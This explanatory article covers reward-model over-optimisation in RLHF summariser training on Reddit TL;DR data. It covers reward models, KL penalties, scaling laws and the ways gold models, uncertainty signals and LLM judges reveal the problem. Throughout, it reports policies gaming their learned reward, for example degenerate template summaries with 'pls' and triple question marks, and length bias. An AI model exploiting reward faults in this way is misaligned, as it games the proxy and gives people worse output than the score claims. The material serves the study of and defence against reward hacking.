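# Over-optimisation of Reward Models in Summarisation Training, and How Policy Optimisers Compare

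## Training a summariser against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where readers can tell a good answer from a poor one but nobody can write a rule for doing so. Summarisation was among its first applications to language. People compare pairs of summaries, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any summary a single score. The language model then learns to write summaries that score highly.

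The score is a proxy for what readers want. The language model trains on this score, not directly on readers' opinions, so long training can raise the score while the summaries stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or sometimes reward hacking. Much of the published evidence on how soon it sets in, and on which training algorithm improves summaries most with a given reward model before it does, comes from a single collection of Reddit posts.

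### The Reddit TL;DR data

Reddit users who write a long post often add a one- or two-sentence summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) started from about 3 million such posts. They removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped any post longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left 287,790 posts. A further filter, mainly on length, kept the posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that differences in length would have less influence on judgements of quality. The final set has 123,169 posts, of which they set aside about 5% for validation.

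The subject matter is narrow, with 54% of the training posts coming from one forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds of all the posts concerning relationships in some way. In an example from the paper, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first real date, at the beach the next day. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." A model trained with human feedback wrote that he was cycling there, that he was nervous and excited, and that he wanted to know what to do and bring. Neither summary is plainly wrong, and a formula that counts shared words would help little in choosing between them.

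The team paid labellers to compare two summaries of the same post and mark which was better on a nine-point confidence scale. Labellers judged each summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. Some summaries came from the original posters and the rest from a succession of models. The dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs in the training data, and the researchers agreed among themselves on 73% of a subset they also labelled. A reward model therefore learns from labels that a second careful reader would reverse more than a quarter of the time.

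Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts instead of news articles, the more usual test at the time, because simple copying does too well on news. Their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to the reference summary. Simple copying does poorly on Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole pipeline in the open in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and they give practical reasons for the dataset's popularity. The texts are short, so training takes little compute, and a bad summary usually has a fault that a judge can identify, such as an omission or an invented fact. Their training splits contain 116,722 posts with human-written summaries and 92,858 preference pairs, so the released preference data is larger than the count in the original paper.

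Researchers still use the dataset. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests a new training algorithm on it, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a defence against over-optimisation.

### First stage: supervised fine-tuning

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe in three stages. The first stage takes a language model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on the human-written summaries. Each example contains, in order, the forum name, the title, the post, the label "TL;DR:", the summary, and a special end marker. The model learns to predict each token of the summary from everything before it. Stiennon and colleagues made a single pass through the data, as did Huang and colleagues.

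Supervised fine-tuning produces the starting model, called the SFT model or the reference model. It already writes passable summaries, but training it to predict the next token penalises an invented fact much like a harmless choice of synonym, and rewards imitation of bad human summaries along with good ones. Stiennon and colleagues measured what the later stages add. Labellers preferred a purely supervised model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time, compared with 61% for a model a tenth of that size that had gone through all three stages.

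### Second stage: the reward model

To build a reward model, engineers usually copy the starting model and attach a small new layer that turns its internal state at the end marker into one number. Call that number r(x, y), the score of summary y for post x. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers summary A to summary B for post x as

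P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is small when the summary that the labeller chose has a much higher score than the other, and large when the order is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labeller chose A:

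| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | P(A preferred) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 5 added to both | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Wider gap | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Wrong order | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the 5 cancels in the subtraction. With the original scores, the gradient pushes A's score up and B's down with equal size (0.27, which is one minus the predicted probability), so the loss doesn't favour raising or lowering both scores together.

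Lambert states that only differences in scores matter, so adding a constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. In the TL;DR data, both summaries in a pair always belong to the same post, so the constant can also differ between posts, such as 5 for one and −3 for the next, without changing the loss. The network uses the same weights for every post, so its scores may turn out roughly comparable across posts, but the training objective does not require this.

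Stiennon and colleagues used this freedom after training, when they shifted their reward model's output so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which affects no prediction. Elsewhere they compare scores in a way the loss does not support. They report that the human summaries their filters removed scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept, and they infer that the removed ones were about 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison. But each post comes with one human summary, so the removed and kept summaries belong to different posts, and no labelled pair trained the model to compare them. The removed summaries may well be worse, since the team also read very short summaries and found them poor, but the 1.6 figure is less certain.

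For two summaries of the same post, a score difference of 1.0 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring one. It is disputed whether reward models get the size of these differences right. Choi and colleagues argue that the order of the scores is more reliable than the distances between them, and they built their algorithm on that premise.

Engineers test a reward model on labelled pairs held out of its training. The TL;DR validation pairs are a fairly hard test. Huang and colleagues counted 47 different pairings of summary sources in the training split and 241 in the validation split, and they attribute the lower accuracy on the validation pairs to this unfamiliar material. The reward model will also have to score unfamiliar summaries in the third stage, as the language model changes.

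### Third stage: reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that gives each possible summary of a post a probability. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model. In each training step, the policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, the frozen reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Choi and colleagues draw 128 posts at each step and sample 8 summaries for each. These steps need no human-written summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could use the larger set of 287,790 posts for them. The algorithms that later sections compare differ mainly in how they turn the scores into adjustments.

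If the score were the only goal, the policy could drift to any text that happened to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is calculated from the logarithm of the ratio of each possible outcome's new probability to its old one. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical.

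Imagine a post for which only three summaries are possible:

| Summary | Reward | Starting model's probability | Policy's probability | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.376 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) = −0.104 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) = −0.069 |

The contributions add up to 0.203 nats. The expected reward rises from 1.30 under the starting model to 1.75 under the policy, a gain of 0.45. The policy scores higher overall if this gain exceeds the penalty, which is β times 0.203. The penalty is 0.20 at β = 1, so the policy scores higher, but it is 0.61 at β = 3, so the starting model does. The two score equally at a β of about 2.2.

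Lambert derives the exact form of the best policy, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each summary by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, β = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. At β = 0.05, which Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, almost all the probability goes to A. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all three rewards, so the arbitrary offset that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open does not change the best policy.

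KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the example gives 0.25 nats. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". In the order used here, the penalty grows large when the policy often writes something that the starting model would almost never write.

A real post has too many possible summaries to list, so the training code samples summaries from the policy, takes the log-probability of each under the policy and the starting model, and averages the difference. The totals are far larger than in the toy case because a summary has dozens of tokens and each can add to the total. The final policies of Stiennon and colleagues were 18 nats from the starting model at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion. An average log-ratio of 18 corresponds to a probability ratio of about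 66 million.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind on which the reward model trained, where its scores are most trustworthy. The second reason concerns over-optimisation. But Ackermann and colleagues point out that the penalty slows training and limits how much the policy can learn, and that some recent work drops it where a fixed rule checks the answers. They warn that dropping it with a learned reward model risks reward hacking.

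### Two meanings of "held-out"

Reports on such training often support a claim of progress with a "held-out" measurement. The phrase covers two quite different checks.

One check is the validation reward, which Choi and colleagues compute exactly like the training reward, with the same reward model, but on posts kept out of training. It can reveal that a policy has learnt tricks specific to its training posts. If the training reward climbs and the validation reward does not, the policy has overfitted.

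The other check uses a scorer that the policy never trained against. This can be human readers, another language model acting as a judge, or a gold reward model, which is a separate reward model that stands in for human judgement in an experiment. Lambert describes a 2022 version by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. Reward models trained on two halves of one dataset are rather similar, so this test would not have revealed a fault common to both.

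The validation reward can rise while the independent measure falls. Suppose a reward model gives too much credit to summaries that end on a confident note. A policy that learns to end every summary that way will score higher on new posts as well as training posts, because the reward model makes the same error on both. Human readers, who don't share the error, may like the summaries less, as labellers did in 2020 when Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an early reward model. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting because an over-optimised policy's ability to earn high reward carries over to new examples, whereas an overfitted model's skill does not.

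## How the reward score and the quality of summaries come apart

A reward model overrates some summaries and underrates others. These errors would largely cancel in a random sample, but each training update shifts probability towards the summaries that scored highest, and a summary can score highest either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the prize is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the top score.

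Random error makes the score too optimistic, but it need not make the summaries worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of any gain in score that is real equals

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

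With equal variances, a summary that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better. Training would improve quality by half as much as the score, and quality would keep rising with the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their experiments to text unlike the reward model's training data. They give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep adding reward for length without limit, even after the extra words stop helping.

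Some kinds of text are too rare to appear in the reward model's training data. Suppose the starting model would write a certain kind of summary once in a million attempts. The 64,832 comparisons in the original TL;DR dataset contain about 130,000 summaries. If all of them had come from the starting model, the expected number of that kind would be 0.13, so labellers would probably never have judged one, and the reward model's score for it would be an extrapolation from other kinds of summary. Reinforcement learning can still gradually make such summaries common, because each step changes the policy a little and the next step's samples come from the changed policy.

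### A worked example with three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A model has three possible outputs for a prompt. Each output has a true acceptability and a spurious score for something irrelevant, and the reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
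|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output 3 is the worst of the three and has the highest reward, but it appears only once in 50 samples. Anyone who tested the reward on the model's ordinary output would find a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability and conclude that it was a good measure of quality.

The best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model reweighted by exp(reward / λ), where λ is the penalty weight that the previous section called β. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans calculates the acceptability in the first and last rows below, and the other values follow from the same formula.

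| λ | P(output 1) | P(output 2) | P(output 3) | Mean reward | Mean acceptability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
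| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

As λ falls, probability at first moves mainly from output 2 to output 1, which improves acceptability. Acceptability peaks at about 0.862, near λ = 0.035. By then output 2 has almost no probability left, and the reward can rise further only by replacing output 1 with output 3. Each replacement gains 0.02 in reward and loses 0.5 in acceptability. Once λ is below about 0.0083, the policy is worse than the untrained model, even though the mean reward rises in every row.

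### The 2020 experiment on Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured this rise and fall using human labellers. They trained a range of policies against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They varied the weight on the KL penalty so that the policies ended at different distances from the starting model. Labellers then judged each policy's summaries against the human-written ones, and the team compared how often labellers preferred the policy's summaries with how often the reward model predicted they would.

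Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The team plotted the peak in human preference but gave no KL value for it in the text, so any precise figure is an estimate from the graph. The text does give a KL of 250 nats for one heavily over-optimised policy. By comparison, penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 with the same reward model produced policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

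At KL 250, the policy's summaries follow a template that scored well on almost any post, with the details filled in. One person had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and goes on to a misspelt complaint about his fitness and an obscene demand for change. All eight samples printed in the paper contain a triple question mark and the phrase "negatively effecting", and end with a plea that includes "pls". Stiennon and colleagues observe that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts. This is mostly true, although one accuses a girlfriend of snooping when the human summary describes her as secretive.

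The early reward model's training data contained nothing like this. By the paper's label counts, only 2,599 of the 47,145 comparisons in that data included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy was 1.8 nats from its starting model.

A separate test suggests where the pleas for help may have come from. The team took human-written summaries from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question 66% of the time. The error is understandable, because such a question often fits the relationship posts that dominate the dataset. The larger 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred that version only about a quarter of the time. Both tests used a later version of the reward model than the one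 behind the KL 250 samples, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time according to the main text, or 66% according to an appendix table. Human judges preferred the improved version 76% of the time.

At moderate distances, the final reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with one another. On pairs of summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, 14 nats from its starting model, the reward model agreed with labellers 62% of the time, down from 70% on pairs from the supervised model. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the pairs had probably become harder to tell apart. Unlike the early reward model, this one had the advantage of training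 on thousands of comparisons between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Tracing such a curve precisely takes more human judgements than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

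The prompts came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained models to follow a broad range of written instructions, rather than from the TL;DR summarisation task. The curves may well have the same shape for summaries, but there is no reason to expect the fitted numbers to be the same.

The team optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training. The starting model generates n answers, and the team keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

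Results for a single prompt are noisy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

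Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a simple formula for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average score to zero. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

Gao and colleagues fit the coefficients α and β to the results separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means that over-optimisation erodes the gain sooner. They chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training.

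The position of the peak follows from the formula. The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is

α − β ln d − β,

which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The gold score therefore peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak gold score of β times d. The curve returns to zero, the quality of the starting model, when ln d = α/β. That value of d is e (about 2.72) times the value at the peak, so the KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak, whatever the coefficients. With invented coefficients:

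| α | β | d at peak | KL at peak | Gold score at peak | KL when back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 10.31 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 7 | 1.36 | 55 |

A modest change in β moves the peak a long way, so a KL value that worked well for one reward model is a poor guide for another. The peak is also broad. In the middle row, the gold score stays within 10% of its maximum from a KL of about 7 to about 44.

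Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grows approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows approximately in proportion to the steps. If that held throughout, then by the same arithmetic a run whose quality peaked at step 1,000 would be back to its starting quality at about step 2,700.

The team varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the number of comparisons at 90,000. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. This corresponds to moving up a row in the table, so larger reward models gave a later and higher peak.

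**Amount of preference data.** More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while making one pass over four times as many improved it substantially. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, however they reached that loss.

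A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore did not appear to exploit the reward model's faults sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, they found that it raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged. A penalised run followed the same gold curve and settled at an earlier point, much as if they had stopped training there. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also restricts how far each update moves the policy, which slows its drift even without an explicit penalty.

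Gao and colleagues found that both improving the gold score and over-optimising took far more KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. They advise against using KL to compare how much optimisation different methods have applied, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the gold or proxy score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found on TL;DR that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality at equal average reward, but the PPO policy was further from the starting model. If one algorithm's quality peaks at a higher KL than another's, it may just use more KL for the same improvement.

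Gao and colleagues also use their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model as the policy trains. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula adds βd ln k to the final gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, using two stages instead of one would raise the score at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.04. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. It must fail once the stages become very short.

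The design leaves out labeller disagreement. The gold model's preferences are always consistent, whereas TL;DR labellers disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. The design also cannot detect faults that the gold and proxy models share, or differences between what labellers choose and what they want.

### When quality does not rise and then fall

Over-optimisation depends on which errors the reward model makes. If the spurious score of output 3 in the example from Gans were 0.8 instead of 1.0, its reward would drop from 0.64 to 0.56, below the 0.62 of output 1. Harder optimisation would then move all the probability to the best output, and acceptability would climb steadily to 0.9. The reward model would still rank the worst output above output 2, but this error would not change the final result. The dividing line is a spurious score of 0.95, where outputs 1 and 3 have equal rewards.

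More generally, whether further optimisation raises true quality depends on the covariance between reward and true quality among the outputs the policy currently produces. This covariance is positive when higher-scoring outputs tend to be better. For the exponential formula above, a small increase in 1/λ changes mean quality at a rate equal to the covariance. Soft best-of-n samples n answers and picks one at random, with odds that favour high scores. Khalaf and colleagues give a matching condition for this method, which is that true quality peaks at the selection strength where the covariance reaches zero.

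In the original three-output example, the covariance is 0.0097 and the correlation is 0.88 before training. Despite this high correlation, the covariance falls to zero near λ = 0.035 and is negative after that, because the main contrast left is between a good output and a worse one with a slightly higher reward.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes, which correspond to the sign of the covariance as optimisation gets stronger:

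| Covariance | True quality |
|---|---|
| Positive throughout | Keeps rising |
| Positive, then negative | Rises, then falls |
| Negative throughout | Falls from the start |
| Negative, then positive | Falls, then rises |

They also claim a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once, for any bounded measure of quality and a broad class of selection methods. That seems too strong. Suppose four outputs have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true qualities 0, 1, 0 and 1, and starting probabilities in the ratio 1 : 10⁻² : 10⁻⁶ : 10⁻¹². As optimisation gets stronger, most of the probability moves from the first output to the second, then the third, then the fourth. Mean quality rises above 0.8, drops below 0.2 and then rises above 0.9. Quality can therefore recover after a fall, although nobody should count on it.

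Khalaf and colleagues' experiments concern the selection of finished answers, not reinforcement learning. In one, they generated 60,000 responses to a single TL;DR prompt and deliberately made the proxy wrong for its highest-scoring responses. True quality rose and then fell as n increased, which the set-up more or less guaranteed. In a more informative experiment, they trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a gold reward model, in some cases after corrupting a quarter of the labels. True quality rose and then fell in some of these runs. They also describe the case where higher proxy scores go with lower true quality throughout, so the best choice is to use the starting model unchanged.

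By the formula in Gans, quality must also keep rising if the spurious part of the reward is independent of true quality among the starting model's outputs. The average effect of the spurious part is then the same at every level of quality and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so training acts as though it were optimising true quality with a heavier penalty. This result agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for random error, and it does not assume a normal distribution.

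It requires extreme errors to be sufficiently rare. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showing that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

A training run may also show only the rising part of the curve because it ends too early. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a run that stopped at KL 15 would show only improvement, as would a run with a reward model that could never be over-optimised.

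## Choosing measures that can reveal over-optimisation

The reward model's score rises in both successful and over-optimised runs, so their training logs look alike. Telling them apart requires a measure that does not depend on that reward model, and such measures take more resources. The table lists five measures, ordered roughly by the resources they need.

| Measure | Set-up | What it can show | What it misses |
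|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Average score of the summaries that the policy writes during training | Whether the algorithm is raising the score at all | Overfitting and over-optimisation |
| Validation reward | The same reward model, on posts outside the training set | Overfitting to the training posts | Errors that the reward model makes on all posts |
| Gold reward model | A second reward model, usually larger, scores the same summaries | The point where the score and simulated quality part | Faults that both models share, and gaps between the gold model and people |
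| LLM judge | A separate language model picks the better of two summaries | Falling quality in a real run, on hundreds of posts | Quality differences that its own biases hide |
| Human raters | People pick the better of two summaries | Whether people prefer the summaries | Small differences, because samples are small and raters disagree |

### Reward on training posts and on new ones

Tracking the training reward requires no extra computation, since the algorithm already needs the scores. It helps catch broken runs, where the score stays flat or collapses. But some training code adjusts the reward before using it. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tried a version of PPO that divides each reward by a running standard deviation. The standard deviation kept growing, so the rewards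 that reached the policy kept shrinking, and training went better once they removed the division. Anyone comparing two reward curves should check that both show the raw score, before any such scaling or KL penalty.

The validation reward takes a little more computing, because the policy must write summaries for a separate set of posts. Using it to choose which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) to keep is also risky, because the highest-scoring checkpoint may be the most over-optimised.

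That risk affects the same paper's comparison of its method, AdvPO, with PPO on TL;DR. AdvPO makes the reward more pessimistic for outputs unfamiliar to the reward model. The team kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, while for AdvPO they chose a checkpoint with a high validation reward where uncertainty was not still rising. On 100 posts, AdvPO's summary won 75 times, lost 18 times and tied 7 times. Some of that margin may come from the checkpoint selection, which protected only AdvPO from over-optimisation.

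### Building a gold reward model for TL;DR

A gold reward model can score any number of summaries, so an experimenter can trace quality through a whole run. Zhang, Ton and colleagues built one for TL;DR with the first generation of LLaMA models, in these steps:

1. They split the human preference pairs at random into two halves, one for the reward models and one to supply posts for reinforcement learning.
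2. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on human-written summaries. They then trained it as the gold model on 90% of the first half and kept 10% for validation.
3. The gold model scored both summaries in each of these pairs. The team replaced the human label with a new one, drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A summary that scored 1.0 higher than its rival therefore had a 73% chance of the "better" label. They also mislabelled 30% of the pairs on purpose.
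4. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the new labels. It reached an accuracy of 76% on the validation pairs.
5. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps of PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke the most severe over-optimisation. Every 10 steps they saved some of the policy's summaries and scored them with both models.

The proxy's score rose strongly, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The random labels in the third step add something like the labeller disagreement that Gao and colleagues' experiments lacked.

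The 76% measures how well the proxy learnt the gold model's labels, not how well the gold model predicts human preferences. It is also hard to interpret. If the team had flipped 30% of the validation labels too, even a perfect copy of the gold model would have matched only 70% of them. So either the validation labels were cleaner than the training labels, or "mislabelling" meant assigning a random label, which would be right half the time.

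Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report the other kind of accuracy, 75.2% on validation data, in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Their gold model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on the TL;DR preference pairs and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues.

A score of 75.2% is probably not far below the highest a model could reach, because labellers disagree with each other. Let q be the share of labellers who prefer summary A in a pair. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The best possible model picks the majority's choice, so it matches a random labeller with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. This sets a ceiling on accuracy. TL;DR labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, the ceiling would be 83%. If instead 44% of pairs were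 unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, it would be 72%. The true ceiling lies between these, although the 75.2% figure also covers dialogues, where agreement may differ.

The experiment defines the gold model's preferences as the truth, so the model's accuracy hardly matters until someone uses the gold score to claim that people would like the summaries. The gold and proxy models in the five steps may well share faults, since they come from the same model family and were trained on the same pairs of summaries.

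Nguyen and colleagues used their gold model without a proxy. They studied Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs, so there was no separate reward model score to plot. They relabelled the TL;DR pairs with the gold model, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on them, and used the gold model to compare the policy's summaries with the preferred ones in the relabelled data. Under weak regularisation, several methods reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then got worse.

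**A warning sign from the reward model itself.** Zhang, Ton and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal. The reward model turns each post and summary into a list of numbers, e, just before it computes the score. Let M be the sum of e eᵀ over all the reward model's training examples, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a new score is

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b is a constant. It is large when e points in a direction that was rare in the training data. With only two directions, and with M equal to 100 along one and 1 along the other, a summary of unit length along the rare direction has ten times the uncertainty of one along the common direction.

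In the gold-model experiment, this uncertainty (U) grew with the gap between proxy and gold scores. Disagreement among three separate 3-billion-parameter reward models, a more common signal, did not track the gap reliably on TL;DR. U requires no labels, so a team can plot it during a real run. But U measures unfamiliarity, so it would also rise if a policy found a new and better way to summarise.

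### LLM judges and their faults

An LLM judge receives the post, two summaries and an instruction, and returns a verdict. It costs far less than human raters, and a team can run it on every checkpoint. Its errors are systematic, so collecting more verdicts does not average them out.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two summaries. If a judge picked whichever summary came first in 30% of pairs, and policy A won 60% of the remaining pairs on merit, A would win 72% of all pairs if its summary always came first and 42% if it always came second.

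| Procedure | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 0.72 |
| A always second | 0.42 |
| Random order | 0.57 |
| Both orders, keeping only consistent verdicts | 0.60 |

Presenting each pair in random order, as Nguyen and colleagues did, removes the bias towards either policy but pulls the result towards 0.50. Zhang, Ton and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each pair in both orders and accepted its verdict only if it was the same both times. If the two verdicts differed or GPT-4 rated the pair a tie, three people judged it and the majority decided.

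**Length and wording.** *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, compared GPT-4's judgements of TL;DR summaries with people's. It tested each of three policies against a PPO policy that always chose its most probable next token. Under one prompt, GPT-4 had to pick the summary that better covered the most important points. The other prompt added an instruction to penalise irrelevant detail and described a good summary as "precise and concise".

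| Policy compared with the PPO opponent | Win rate, simple prompt | Win rate, concise prompt | Win rate, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 13% | 12% | 17% |

DPO loses to PPO when GPT-4 judges the summaries with the simple prompt, but wins with the concise prompt. The team found that GPT-4 picked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did under the simple prompt, so they used the concise prompt for their main results.

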